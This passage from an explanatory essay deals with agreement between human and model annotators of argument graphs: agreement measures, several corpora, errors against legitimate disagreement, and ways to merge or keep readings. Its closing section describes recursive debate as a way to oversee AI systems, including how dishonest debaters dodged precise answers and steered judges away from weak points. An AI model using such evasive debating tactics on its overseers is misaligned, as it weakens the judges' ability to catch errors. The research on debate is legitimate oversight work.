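The second sentence of the bridge passage has fifteen words. B kept it whole, while A cut it into two claims of seven words each and dropped the "and". A and B agree on fourteen of the fifteen words if we compare word by word, but on nothing if we compare whole units.

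A common solution is to count two units as a match if they overlap enough, and then calculate F1. The score depends heavily on how much overlap is required. In Wacholder and colleagues' study of blog comments, the five students' average scores for marking passages that responded to earlier comments were between 48 and 56 out of 100 when the passages had to match almost exactly, and between 79 and 85 when an overlap of just over 10 per cent was enough. A and B would match under that looser rule, but not if the overlap had to cover at least half of both units, because each of A's claims covers only 47 per cent of B's sentence.

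WindowDiff compares the boundaries instead. It slides a window of fixed length along the text and records how often the two analysts have a different number of boundaries inside it. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and the measure does not correct for chance. If the analysts place a boundary one word apart, the score usually rises only slightly, because most windows that contain one version of the boundary also contain the other.

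Krippendorff's version of alpha for boundaries, written αᵤ, squares the distances between them. Where two units overlap, their disagreement is the squared distance between their starting points plus the squared distance between their end points. If one analyst marks a unit and the other marks nothing there, the disagreement is the squared length of the unit. Measured in words, these are the costs for the bridge sentence:

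| Compared with B's single unit, the other analyst… | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| leaves out the first word | 1² = 1 |
| splits the sentence as A did | 8² + 8² = 128 |
| marks nothing | 15² = 225 |

The calculation then divides the total disagreement by the disagreement expected if the units were placed at random, and subtracts the result from 1. A dropped word hardly affects the score, but splitting a unit counts as a serious disagreement.

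Alpha for boundaries compares every pair of overlapping units. The gamma measure first works out which unit in one annotation corresponds to which unit in the other. *Seshat* (2020), which describes software for annotating speech recordings, sets out the steps. The software calculates a distance between units from their positions and their labels, giving both equal weight. It then aligns the units and adds up the distances, and the total is called the disorder of the alignment. Gamma uses the alignment with the least disorder:

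γ = 1 − disorder / expected disorder

The penalty for an unpaired unit is normally 1. In the bridge sentence, gamma would pair B's unit with one of A's claims, with a penalty of about 0.13 for the difference in position, and leave A's other claim unpaired, with a penalty of 1. Most of the disagreement then comes from A's extra unit, which seems a fair description of what happened. But gamma is undefined if one annotator marks nothing, so *LLMs as Span Annotators* had to skip such texts when calculating it.

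### Comparing whole graphs

All these measures treat each unit or link separately. In *Linking the Thoughts*, Kirschner, Eckle-Kohler and Gurevych developed a measure that accounts for the paths in a graph. They used it on the introductions and discussions of 24 German articles on educational research.

One passage from their articles makes three statements: (a) school grades have severe consequences for students' academic careers, (b) students with good grades can choose among many careers, and (c) teachers' judgements must therefore be accurate. On one reading, a supports b and b supports c. On another, a and b both support c directly. Each graph has two links, and they share only the one from b to c, which gives an F1 of 0.50. Yet on both readings a supports c, directly or through b.

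The graph measure gives partial credit when two statements linked directly in one graph are connected only through intermediate statements in the other. For each link in the first graph, it takes the shortest path between the same two statements in the second and scores the link as 1 divided by the length of that path, or 0 if there is no path.

1. In the graph with two direct links, the link from b to c also appears in the chain, so it scores 1. The link from a to c corresponds to a path of two links, so it scores 1/2. The average is 0.75.
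2. In the chain, the link from b to c scores 1 again. The link from a to b has no counterpart in the other graph, so it scores 0. The average is 0.50.
3. The mean of the two averages is 0.625.

Comparing the graphs in both directions can also show whether one annotator drew different links or just fewer. One annotator drew about 50 links per article, while the others averaged 77 to 120. The others' graphs largely contained this annotator's links (scores of 0.63 to 0.68), but the scores in the other direction were only 0.29 to 0.41. This annotator had mostly kept to links the text made explicit.

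The measure does not distinguish supporting links from attacking ones, and half credit for a two-step path is only a convention. It is suitable for checking whether two analysts found the same reasons. Testing what happens when a claim fails may need a stricter measure, because if b is false, a still supports c on one graph but not on the other.

### Recent corpora

In *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had two annotators work on each of 226 Chinese high-school essays. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95 for boundaries and 0.68 for links, which the annotators had to sort into 14 types, such as examples, citations and contrasts.

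The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because the task was much easier than deciding whether to cut a sentence at "and". The sentences already had labels from an earlier round of annotation, and two experts used those labels to set the boundaries. They mostly had to join neighbouring sentences of the same type that discussed the same thing, which turned 4,726 sentences into 3,458 units.

In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, five annotators divided raw text from a French citizen consultation into units. Their average WindowDiff was 0.09, which the paper calls strong agreement. F1 was 0.72 when units had to overlap by at least half, but 0.42 when they had to match exactly. The annotators usually found the same points but often disagreed about where each one started or ended.

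The annotators also labelled passages as proposals, premises, or statements of a feeling or observation, with a kappa of 0.54. They agreed well on proposals (an F1 of 0.80), but less well on premises (0.61) and statements (0.52). A citizen's complaint is often also the reason for a proposal, so it can reasonably be labelled as either a premise or a statement. When the researchers merged these two categories, the F1 for the combined category was 0.78.

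*Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026) compares annotators across languages using official voting brochures, which Switzerland publishes in German, French, Italian and Romansh with matching arguments for and against each proposal. The researchers divided brochures on 53 votes into corresponding segments, and three native speakers annotated each language version. Across all twelve annotators, alpha was 0.55 for the type of segment (claim, premise or neither) and 0.62 for the links, counting both the target and whether the link meant support or attack.

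Annotators' individual habits affected agreement more than their language did. French and German annotators agreed with each other about as well as with colleagues working in their own language. But agreement on types ranged from 0.23 for one pair of annotators to 0.86 for another, and many of the low scores came from pairs that included one Italian annotator, who used the label "claim" unusually often.

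A team can also agree on how many claims a sentence makes without agreeing on what those claims are. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators found the same number of claims in 93 per cent of the scientific sentences they annotated in common. But when they broke each claim into a subject, a predicate and an object, alpha was about 0.65 for subjects and objects and 0.46 for predicates.

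### Earlier corpora

*Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) presents the best-known older corpus. Three annotators worked separately on 80 of its 402 English essays. *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method on 50 reviews that students wrote of each other's business plans. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (Stahl, Michel and colleagues, 2024) tested three annotators on 120 essays by German schoolchildren.

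The table also includes the corpora of Morio and Fujita, Kirschner and colleagues, and Peldszus and Stede. Blank cells mean the study reported no separate score.

| Source | Text | Analysts | Boundaries | Type of unit | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrad and colleagues | Swiss voting brochures | 12 | Set in advance | α 0.55 | α 0.62 |
| *The GDN-CC Dataset* | French consultation answers | 5 | WindowDiff 0.09; F1 0.42 for exact matches | κ 0.54 | |
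| Ren and colleagues | Chinese school essays | 2 per essay | κ 0.95 | | κ 0.68 |
| Stahl and colleagues | German school essays | 3 | Scored together with type | α 0.81 | α 0.58 |
| Wambsganss and colleagues | German peer reviews | 3 | αᵤ 0.44 (claims), 0.48 (premises) | α 0.55 (claims), 0.51 (premises) | α 0.49 (support) |
| Morio and Fujita | Japanese discussion threads | 3 | Whole sentences | κ 0.53 to 0.55 | κ 0.42 |
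| Stab and Gurevych | English essays | 3 | αᵤ 0.77 (includes type) | κ 0.64 (claims), 0.83 (premises), 0.88 (main claims) | κ 0.71 (support), 0.74 (attack) |
| Kirschner and colleagues | German scientific articles | 3 or 4 | Whole sentences | | κ 0.53 |
| Peldszus and Stede | German texts of five segments | 26 | Set in advance | κ 0.58 | κ 0.49 (target) |

Krippendorff's rule of thumb treats scores of 0.80 or more as reliable and scores from 0.67 to 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Only two of the corpora reach 0.67 for links. A more generous scale from 1977 calls scores between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", and many of these papers use it instead. Wambsganss and colleagues conclude from an alpha of 0.49 that people can annotate links reliably, but on Krippendorff's scale that score is too low even for tentative conclusions. James notes that researchers don't universally accept any of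 these thresholds.

The essays and the peer reviews also show how misleading raw agreement can be. Annotators of the essays made the same decision about 92 per cent of possible support links, and annotators of the peer reviews about 94 per cent. But of the links that at least one of two annotators drew, both drew about 60 per cent in the essays and only 35 per cent in the peer reviews. (Both papers describe these last figures as the probability that one annotator draws a link if another has drawn it. That can't be right, because with the raw agreement and chance-corrected scores they report, that probability would be about 75 per cent for the essays and 52 per cent for the peer reviews.)

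### Why the scores can't be ranked

The scores in the table don't show which kinds of text are easier to annotate, even where two studies used the same measure. Chinese essays scored higher than Swiss brochures, for example, but they may not be easier to annotate.

One reason is that each study chose which possible links to count. An article of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs of sentences, and annotators usually link only 1 or 2 per cent of them. Kirschner and colleagues therefore left out sentences that were far apart, which reduced the number of pairs to 564. Kappa was 0.45 for adjacent sentences and fell to 0.18 for the most distant ones they included. For all these pairs together it was 0.53, higher than at any single distance, because pooling the pairs gives annotators credit for knowing that distant sentences are rarely linked.

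Stab and Gurevych's agreement score for links was about 0.80 in an earlier study and about 0.10 lower in the later one. They attribute the drop to a change in the task. Only the earlier annotators also linked each claim to the essay's main claim, which is easy. The drop is not evidence that the later annotators were worse at drawing the difficult links.

The choice of measure can change how texts rank for agreement. Wacholder and colleagues calculated F1 and alpha for five threads of blog comments. The thread about Android phones came second on F1 and last on alpha.

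Small samples add further uncertainty. In the study of scientific claims, three annotators had an alpha of 0.80 for deciding which of 60 sentences contained a claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.92, so the true value could be anywhere from just below Krippendorff's lower mark to well above the higher one. James recommends that researchers always report such intervals, but most of the corpora in the table were reported without them.

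The rate of unanimous agreement also tends to fall as the number of annotators rises. All twelve of Conrad and colleagues' annotators chose the same type for only 29 per cent of segments, but if each of twelve people independently chose the majority label 90 per cent of the time, they would all choose it for only 28 per cent.

### How disagreements carry over

Most agreement scores for links come from annotators who were already working with the same units. Ren and colleagues fixed the unit boundaries before anyone drew links, and Stab and Gurevych merged the annotators' units first. Stahl and colleagues counted only links between units on which at least two annotators largely agreed. Even so, their alpha was 0.81 for units and 0.58 for links, and they attribute the lower score partly to disagreements about the units.

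Two people who start from raw text would therefore probably agree less about links than the table suggests. Suppose 80 per cent of one analyst's claims have a counterpart in the other's graph, and that when both claims in a link have counterparts, the other analyst draws the same link 60 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38 per cent, of the first analyst's links will also appear in the second's graph.

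One of Stab and Gurevych's annotators often didn't split sentences that contained both a claim and a premise, so the graph omitted the link between them. Annotators also tended to miss concessions, such as the first half of "Although technology sometimes complicates life, its convenience outweighs its drawbacks". If annotators don't split that sentence at the comma, the graph omits an attack relation.

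Disagreements can also spread in the other direction. Wambsganss and colleagues give the example of a student who writes that customers would have to wait twice as long for their parcels, because the company orders products from other sellers and packs them itself. The student cites the business plan to support the statement about packing. That statement is a premise for the one about waiting, but if an annotator leaves out the statement about waiting, it becomes the claim of a shorter argument. Annotators who disagree about whether to include the statement about waiting therefore also disagree about the type of the statement about packing.

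Some boundary disagreements don't harm the graph. When Wambsganss and colleagues looked through ten reviews, they found that annotators differed over whether to include "because", "I think that" or the final full stop. Some accidentally missed the first or last letter of a word.

### Genre and training

Clearly organised arguments are easier to annotate. Stab and Gurevych's annotators agreed most on main claims, which usually appear in an essay's introduction or conclusion. The Swiss brochures present each side separately, so the section often shows which side a statement supports. All twelve annotators chose the same label (support or attack) for 67 per cent of the links.

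Agreement was low on Morio and Fujita's discussion threads. Kappa for links was 0.42, rising to 0.47 when the researchers linked every premise directly to its final claim. Morio and Fujita compare this with the scores of around 0.7 for the English essays and attribute the difference to the posts, which were often badly structured. Their explanation is plausible, though the two projects also used different annotators and rules.

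The effect of training is easier to test, because researchers can measure the same people before and after it. Peldszus and Stede mention a project on rhetorical relations, such as elaboration and contrast, in which agreement between professional annotators rose from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.82 after extensive training.

In one study, 26 students heard a five-minute introduction, read the guidelines for about half an hour and then graphed 23 texts in about 45 minutes. The researchers had written the texts, each with five segments and no irrelevant material. Agreement was 0.38 (kappa) for the complete graph, including who was speaking, what each segment did, which segment it targeted and whether it worked only in combination with another. Some students almost always chose the first segment as the central claim, even when the next one began with a word that marked it as the conclusion.

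Peldszus and Stede then ranked the students by how well the central claims they identified matched the researchers' own answers. Among the top six, kappa for the complete graph was 0.69. This suggests that careful readers can agree fairly well on short, clear texts after minimal training. But students selected for matching the same answers were bound to agree better with each other on at least that part of the task. According to Stab and Gurevych, three expert annotators later reached 0.83 on 112 similarly short texts.

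Training can also raise agreement by teaching annotators the same arbitrary rule. If a project told them to always treat the first sentence as the conclusion, they would agree perfectly on the conclusion but often be wrong.

### Agreement between language models and people

Researchers increasingly compare language models with human annotators. Conrad and colleagues gave the Swiss brochures to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed, with a description of the scheme but no worked examples. It chose the same segment type as the human majority 60 per cent of the time. In each language, roughly 500 segments that the majority had labelled as premises were labelled as claims by the model. Human annotators also found this distinction the hardest.

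SwissBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on part of the annotated data, matched the majority on 87 per cent of the segments in brochures it had not seen. It probably learned how this group of annotators distinguishes claims from premises, since it seems unlikely to understand Swiss politics better than GPT-5.4. The annotators had a workshop and individual feedback to help them learn the same distinction.

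On the French consultation, an older model, GPT-4.1, did about as well as people at dividing answers into units. Its F1 with the human annotations was 0.75, compared with 0.72 between the human annotators themselves. Averaging over answers instead of units reverses the order, with 0.73 for the model and 0.77 for people. Here too, a small model trained on the annotations did better than both, with 0.82. A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other if it learns what they have in common and not the habits of any one of them.

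A broader comparison suggests that models agree less with people on tasks where people agree less with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies, none of them about argument structure. In the seven with better human agreement, alpha between people averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. In the other seven, alpha between people averaged 0.28, and the models' agreement with people was also lower.

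Agreement among models is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, three language models gave the same label to 79 per cent of the items, and alpha was 0.71. But this alpha includes nine judgements per item, three from each model, so it partly measures how consistently each model repeats its own answer.

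## Telling mistakes from legitimate differences, and what to do with each

A low agreement score shows that analysts drew different graphs, but not why. Suppose a third analyst, C, graphs the bridge passage and leaves out the claim that the last full repair was in 1988. C may have overlooked it, or may have had to guess because the guidelines don't explain whether background facts belong in the graph. C may also have followed clear guidelines and concluded that the writer mentioned the date only in passing. C's graph looks the same in all three cases, but it needs correcting only if C overlooked the claim. If the guidelines had a gap, they need a new rule, and if C's reading was defensible, nothing needs to change.

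The simplest test is to show C another analyst's graph and ask about the difference. Someone who overlooked a claim will probably add it at once, someone who guessed can name the missing rule, and someone with a different reading can defend it. But people sometimes give in out of politeness or hold out out of pride, and C's confidence isn't a reliable sign either. Cacean points out that people can reach different admissible readings without noticing the alternatives. A passage can therefore seem clear to every analyst and still be ambiguous.

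### How many disagreements are mistakes?

Lindahl studied why annotators disagreed in two Swedish corpora. In one, four annotators read 4,028 tweets by political parties and their leaders, with at least three reading each tweet, and marked whatever the writer expressed a positive or negative attitude towards. In the other, eight annotators marked the argumentation in nine forum threads. Lindahl sorted examples of disagreement by whether the annotators differed over where a passage started and ended, whether there was anything to mark, or whether the attitude was positive or negative.

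She doesn't count each kind of disagreement, but her figures for tweets with three annotators allow a rough estimate. The annotators treated about 59 per cent of the words identically. For another 40 per cent, some annotators marked the word and others didn't, but nobody disagreed about the attitude. Only about 2 per cent of the words received both a positive and a negative label. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about boundaries or whether to mark anything, and these figures can't separate the two.

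Even opposite labels can express the same reading. One tweet says that not discriminating between people is a matter of respect. One annotator marked the whole statement, including the "not", as something the party favours. Two others left out the "not" and marked discrimination as something the party opposes.

Lindahl attributes little of the disagreement to mistakes, but *Disagreement space in argument analysis* (Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed, 2022) attributes most of it to them. Two trained annotators independently graphed 67 excerpts from the BBC political discussion programme *Question Time*, and a senior analyst compared the graphs and sorted 1,402 disagreements. Of these, 65 per cent were errors, meaning that an annotator had broken a rule in the manual. Another 20 per cent were "fuzzy", because vague language allowed slightly different versions. The remaining 15 per cent were ambiguous,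 because the words supported two clearly distinct readings.

| What the annotators disagreed about | Errors | Fuzzy | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to split the text | 118 | | 47 |
| How to reword a claim so that it makes sense alone | 258 | 176 | 14 |
| How claims are related | 355 | 47 | 146 |
| Whether to keep words such as "because" or "I think" | 130 | 40 | |
| Grammar | 46 | | |
| Gaps or interruptions in the transcript | | 25 | |
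| Total | 907 | 288 | 207 |

In one ambiguous passage, the politician Andy Burnham said that coronavirus cases were at their highest since January but that this wasn't leading to hospital admissions. He ended with "So creeping up." One annotator thought he meant that cases were creeping up, and the other thought he meant deaths.

Some of the errors were trivial, such as a wrong capital letter, while others changed the argument, such as an arrow pointing from the conclusion to the premise. But a few of the rules are open to dispute. The manual requires annotators to split an "if… then" sentence and treat one half as a reason for the other. An annotator who kept the sentence whole because the speaker asserted neither half would have made an error by the manual's standard, even though that choice is logically sound.

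The manual's rules may also explain much of the contrast with Lindahl's results. Her annotators could mark passages of any length, so choosing a different boundary broke no rule. A project with more rules can count more disagreements as errors. The 65 per cent also depends on one person's judgement, and Hautli-Janisz and colleagues don't report whether a second analyst would have sorted the cases the same way.

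Mistakes were much rarer in a study of rhetorical relations, such as cause and contrast, between parts of a text. Hewett and Stede (2025), in *Disagreements in analyses of rhetorical text structure*, compared pairs of analyses, and one of them judged the mismatches as a third annotator. In German newspaper texts, two annotators had connected the same passages but chosen different relations 135 times. The judge thought one annotator was wrong in only 25 of these cases. In 72, the text was vague enough for either choice, and in 28, both relations applied. The judge couldn't decide 15 cases without more context. (These figures add up to 140, so at least one must be slightly off.)

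The conditions favoured a low error rate, because both annotators always worked with the same units and, for some of the texts, someone had corrected obvious errors before the comparison. The share of disagreements that are mistakes therefore depends on the rules and on how much checking has already happened, so a project can't use the figure from another corpus.

### Why better theory may not bring agreement

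The usual response to low agreement is to tighten the guidelines until the score passes some threshold. Cacean argues that this may never work for argument graphs, however careful the analysts are.

Researchers want analysts to agree so that a difference between the graphs of two texts shows that the texts themselves differ. If analysts draw different graphs of the same text, that difference might come from the analysts instead. But disagreement between analysts shows that somebody made a mistake only if each text has exactly one correct graph.

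Cacean suspects that the usual thresholds also rely on this assumption. Suppose an annotator chooses one of ten labels at random. The annotator will be right 10 per cent of the time if only one label is correct, but 50 per cent of the time if five are acceptable. In either case, two such annotators would agree no more often than chance predicts, so their chance-corrected score would be about 0. The score alone therefore can't show how much of the work is wrong, and a threshold that suits a clear text may be too strict for an ambiguous one.

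Researchers could instead ask only questions that everyone answers the same way, but the purpose of the research limits how far they can simplify their categories. In Cacean's example, two readers disagree about whether a passage describes an owner who loves a car, but agree that the owner drives it. Asking who drives the car would get perfect agreement, but wouldn't help a study of people's feelings about their cars. Likewise, analysts could agree almost perfectly on how often a text contains the word "because", but this wouldn't show which claims support which.

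Theories of argument don't always settle which of several competing readings is best. An analyst can reconstruct each reading in full and compare them, but as in the affirmative action example, the choice often depends on which premises seem plausible, and people with different background knowledge disagree about that. Argumentation schemes don't remove the problem, because some arguments fit no scheme on the list and others fit several. Cacean also finds no systematic theory behind the schemes that would determine which one to use.

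A structural engineer and a haulier could therefore each reconstruct the bridge passage carefully, resolve every doubt they had, and still end up with different graphs. Low agreement between them would not mean that either had done bad work. Cacean also concludes that if the only aim is to bring analysts closer together, there is no clear reason to teach them reconstruction, which takes a lot of training. Cacean's own annotation scheme has only support and attack arrows, and annotators don't rewrite arguments as premises and conclusions.

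Cacean's argument shows that reconstruction can't guarantee agreement. Cacean uses theory and worked examples, not an experiment, to answer whether it helps on average. A direct test would train one group of analysts to reconstruct arguments and another to work without reconstruction, then compare how much the analysts within each group agree on the same texts. Cacean's argument doesn't explain every low score, since the *Question Time* annotators made many mistakes in the same graphs that contained legitimate differences.

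### What tighter guidelines change

Better guidelines appear to have raised agreement in at least one study, which might seem to count against Cacean. In *Increasing Argument Annotation Reproducibility by Using Inter-annotator Agreement to Improve Guidelines*, by Teruel, Cardellino and colleagues, four people annotated judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They had particular trouble with "major claims", statements of the author's overall position, and one pair never gave that label to the same passage. The researchers merged major claims with ordinary claims, and kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.51 for one pair and from 0.56 to 0.64 for the other.

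But the researchers had only recalculated the scores for the same annotations with one distinction removed. The annotators' readings of the judgments were no closer than before, and the score no longer included one of the differences between them. Removing the distinction is sensible if nobody needs it, which was the researchers' view, but it also removes the label for a judgment's main conclusion, which some people may want to find.

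Teruel and colleagues also wrote a new rule for statements by the Court itself. Annotators had confused the Court's claims with facts and principles of law, which is understandable because a court's ruling can become law. The new rule labels such a statement a claim in the judgment where the Court first makes it, and a premise when a later judgment cites it. These labels reflect a real change in the statement's legal status between the two judgments. But within the first judgment, the Court may also use the statement as a premise for its next conclusion, and labeling it a claim there is a convention. The study reports no agreement scores under the new guidelines, so we can't tell from it whether the rule helped.

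One way to tell clarification from convention is to imagine the opposite rule. If it would fit the text and produce agreement equally well, the original rule is a convention. Hewett and Stede describe a harmless example, a text of the form "If A, then B. Then C." An annotator can join B and C and attach the condition to both, or attach the condition to each separately. Both diagrams mean the same thing, so a project loses nothing by requiring one of them.

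A convention does more damage when the possible graphs have different meanings. Hewett and Stede mention a text about raising children in which the connection between two passages depends on whether "all families" includes single parents. A rule to take "all" literally would make annotators agree, but it could also make them all misread the writer. The list of permitted subtopics raised agreement among Pastor and Oostdijk's students, but it also limited what they could count and didn't make the tweets clearer.

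Revising guidelines has other drawbacks. Annotators have to learn the new rules, and someone has to redo or discard the earlier work. Each added rule is also one more that a tired annotator can break.

### Discussion, votes and adjudicators

Even good guidelines leave some disagreements, which most projects then resolve to produce a single graph. Discussion is good at catching oversights. When only one of Lindahl's annotators had marked a passage as argumentation, the others often agreed with that annotator after discussing it. They may have been focusing on different things in the text and had no objection to that reading.

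The drawback of discussion is that the agreement it produces isn't evidence that other people would agree. Cacean stresses that only independent work can provide such evidence. The group may just adopt the view of its most persuasive member. A project that uses discussion therefore needs to save each analyst's graph first.

Majority voting takes less work and, according to Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, is by far the most common method. It removes isolated slips, but it would also have outvoted Lindahl's lone annotators in the cases where their colleagues later agreed with them.

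Voting has a further problem with graphs, because a set of arrows that each won a majority may not make sense together. Suppose three analysts graph the sentence about the ten-minute detour:

- A draws a support arrow from the detour to closing the bridge.
- B adds the complaint that closure would delay lorry drivers, which attacks closing the bridge. The detour attacks the complaint.
- C adds the same complaint, but accepts that there would be a delay. In C's graph, the detour attacks the arrow from the complaint to the conclusion, because the delay is too short to matter.

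The attack from the complaint to the conclusion gets two votes out of three, so it stays. Each arrow from the detour gets only one vote, so they all disappear. All three analysts thought the detour helped the case for closure, yet the merged graph contains an objection to closure and no reply.

Some projects try to improve the vote by removing unreliable annotators. Lindahl describes one that excluded people who failed hidden test questions or who agreed too little with everyone else. Failing a question with a known answer is good evidence of carelessness, but frequent disagreement is weaker evidence because the annotator may just have an unusual but defensible way of reading.

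An adjudicator, usually an expert who reviews the competing versions, can avoid incoherent results by considering the graph as a whole. This works well when one annotator has clearly broken a rule. If the text is ambiguous, the adjudicator only adds another reading, which is then given more authority than the rest. Experts are also expensive and may disagree with one another. Hewett and Stede acknowledge this limitation in their own study, where a single judge decided which differences were legitimate, and recommend adding a second expert.

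### Treating readings as a distribution

All these methods try to turn several graphs into one. Cacean proposes keeping the variation and measuring it, much as scientists do with repeated measurements. A sensitive voltmeter gives a slightly different reading each time, so a small difference between two batteries may be noise. A scientist therefore measures each battery several times and tests whether the batteries differ by more than the meter's usual variation.

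In Cacean's version, graphs made by trained analysts take the place of repeated measurements. Each graph is a random draw from all the graphs such analysts would produce. A voltmeter's measurements vary because of error around one true value, but an ambiguous text has no single true graph, so Cacean studies the distribution of readings itself. A text may then have no correct number of objections, but it still has an expected number, which is the average over all readings, weighted by their probability.

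Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one editorial answers more objections than another. Several analysts graph each text. The researcher starts by assuming that the expected number of answered objections is the same for both texts, and that any difference comes from who happened to read which one. The researcher calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be under that assumption, and concludes that the texts differ if the probability is 5 per cent or less.

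The simple formula for repeated measurements shows how the number of analysts matters. With *n* analysts per text, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is

(mean₁ − mean₂) ± 1.96 × √(σ₁²/n + σ₂²/n)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the analysts' counts vary for each text. In an invented example, analysts find 7.5 objections on average in one editorial and 6 in the other, and both standard deviations are known to be 2.

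| Analysts per text | Interval for the difference | Can the researcher conclude that the texts differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.4 to 5.4 | No |
| 10 | −0.3 to 3.3 | No |
| 20 | 0.3 to 2.7 | Yes |

Whole graphs need a more complicated model because so many are possible. Two claims can have a support or an attack arrow in either direction, and each of these four arrows can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. Four claims form six pairs, so they can be connected in 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, ways. Cacean reduces the number by including only claims and connections that at least one analyst has drawn.

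In one of Cacean's examples, three analysts agree that claim 1 supports claim 2. One connects claims 2 and 3 with a support arrow and another with an attack arrow, while the third leaves out claim 3 and adds claim 4 as an attack on claim 2. That gives three options for claims 2 and 3 (support, attack or no connection) and two for claims 2 and 4 (attack or no connection). The model therefore contains six graphs, three of which nobody drew. It estimates the probability of each option as the share of analysts who chose it, then multiplies these to get the probability of a graph. One of the three analysts drew the support arrow and two left out claim 4, so the graph with the support arrow and without claim 4 has an estimated probability of 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9.

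Multiplying is correct only if the choices are independent. Cacean makes exceptions for objections with an unclear target and for different ways of dividing the same passage. In these cases choosing one option rules out another, so the model treats the alternatives as a single choice. But choices can also depend on each other in other ways. Analyst B added the complaint about delay only because B read the detour as a reply to it. Without a further exception, the model would assign some probability to a graph that contains the complaint but not the reply, similar to the incoherent result of the vote.

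The main practical difficulty is the number of analysts needed. Two graphs give little evidence of how readings are distributed, and rare readings may not appear in a small sample. The spread also varies from text to text, because some writers label their reasons more clearly than others. Under the standard method, two analysts might both graph ten texts out of a hundred, and if they agreed well enough, one of them could finish the rest, for a total of 110 graphs. Under Cacean's method, every text needs its own group of analysts, so a hundred texts with 20 analysts each would require 2,000 graphs.

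Mistakes are also a problem, because the model treats every graph as a correct reading. Cacean accepts that analysts make mistakes, but thinks checking every graph by hand is too much work and suggests preventing errors instead, for example by avoiding fatigue. If errors are as common as they were in the *Question Time* excerpts, a significant difference between two texts might mean only that one was harder to annotate. Cacean doesn't apply the method to realistic data, and the calculations for whole graphs may be too demanding without further shortcuts. For now, the method is mainly a precise account of what researchers would need to know to draw conclusions from graphs that legitimately differ.

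### Publishing every graph

An easier option is to publish all the graphs and let others decide how to use them. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues did this with both graphs of each *Question Time* excerpt. Two graphs are too few for Cacean's method, but they show that a passage has at least two readings. Merging would have hidden this, and nobody can recover the separate graphs from a merged one. Other researchers can also use the separate graphs to test a different way of merging or to check whether a supposed mistake really was one. Lindahl argues that more corpora should be available in this form, because disagreement is hard to study when most published data has had it removed.

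One objection to leaving the analyses unmerged is that many users need a single answer. A program needs a target to learn from, and a ministry that commissions a map of a debate may want only one. Unmerged data also includes every mistake the analysts made. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues partly solve this by publishing their classification of the disagreements alongside the graphs, so users can correct the errors and keep the ambiguous cases.

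Programs can also learn from the full range of annotators' answers instead of a single one. Lindahl notes, however, that few people have tried this with arguments, and it made no real difference in Pastor and Oostdijk's experiment with tweets. Choosing a single label doesn't guarantee that a program will learn it, either. When Teruel and colleagues trained a program on their court judgments, it failed to recognise any major claims, the category that had also divided the annotators. This may be partly because major claims were rare in the data.

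People who need a single graph can still choose one from a published set and check whether their conclusion depends on the choice. For example, if the cracks in the bridge are only in the paint, there is still some reason to close the bridge according to A's original graph, but none according to B's. A council official who had only one of the graphs couldn't tell that the answer depended on who drew it.

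## How the choice of subclaims decides what a debate judge checks

The judge of a recursive debate is in much the same position as that council official. They see one branch of one breakdown and can't tell what question another breakdown would have raised. Debate also has a conflict of interest that annotation projects don't, because the debater who breaks up the claim is trying to win.

### From a question to one small dispute

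Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two systems, Alice and Bob, that disagree about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and Alice loses if she later switches to Hawaii. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The question now depends on how long a passport takes, which the judge can look up. Nobody has compared the beaches or the weather, because each debater has to answer the last point.

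Their example from mathematics has explicit subclaims. Alice states how many prime numbers there are in a range and how many are in each half of it. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob names that half, and Alice divides it again. In a small case, Alice might claim that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13):

1. Alice says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the three.
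2. Alice says that there is one from 9 to 12 and there are two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice says that 13 to 14 contains one and 15 to 16 contains one. Bob disputes the count for 15 to 16.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob disputes 15.
5. The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

The judge has checked a few additions and one number. Longer problems need few extra rounds, because each round halves what is left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies the same halving to any long calculation, so a million steps would take about twenty rounds.

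Alice can't hide an error in how she divides the range, because the rules fix where to divide it and the judge can add up the parts. In a prose argument, the debater chooses how to divide the claim, and the judge can't use addition to check that the parts make up the whole.

In 2019 and 2020, a research team tested debate with people in every role. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team therefore replaced free discussion with structured rounds:

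1. Each debater gives an answer and supports it with several subclaims.
2. Each debater reads the other's subclaims and objects to any that seem wrong.
3. One disputed subclaim, together with the objection to it, becomes the topic of the next round.
4. The debaters support their sides of that dispute with new subclaims, and the process repeats.
5. The judge decides who won the last round, and that person wins the whole debate.

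In step 3, Barnes and Christiano let a debater who wants to continue choose the dispute by giving up a small part of their score. If both debaters are willing to do this, chance decides which of them chooses, and if neither is, the debate ends. Picking at random between disputes proposed by each debater would instead let a dishonest debater bring up the same question at every opportunity, and the debate might never reach anything small enough to judge.

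### The bridge passage as two debate trees

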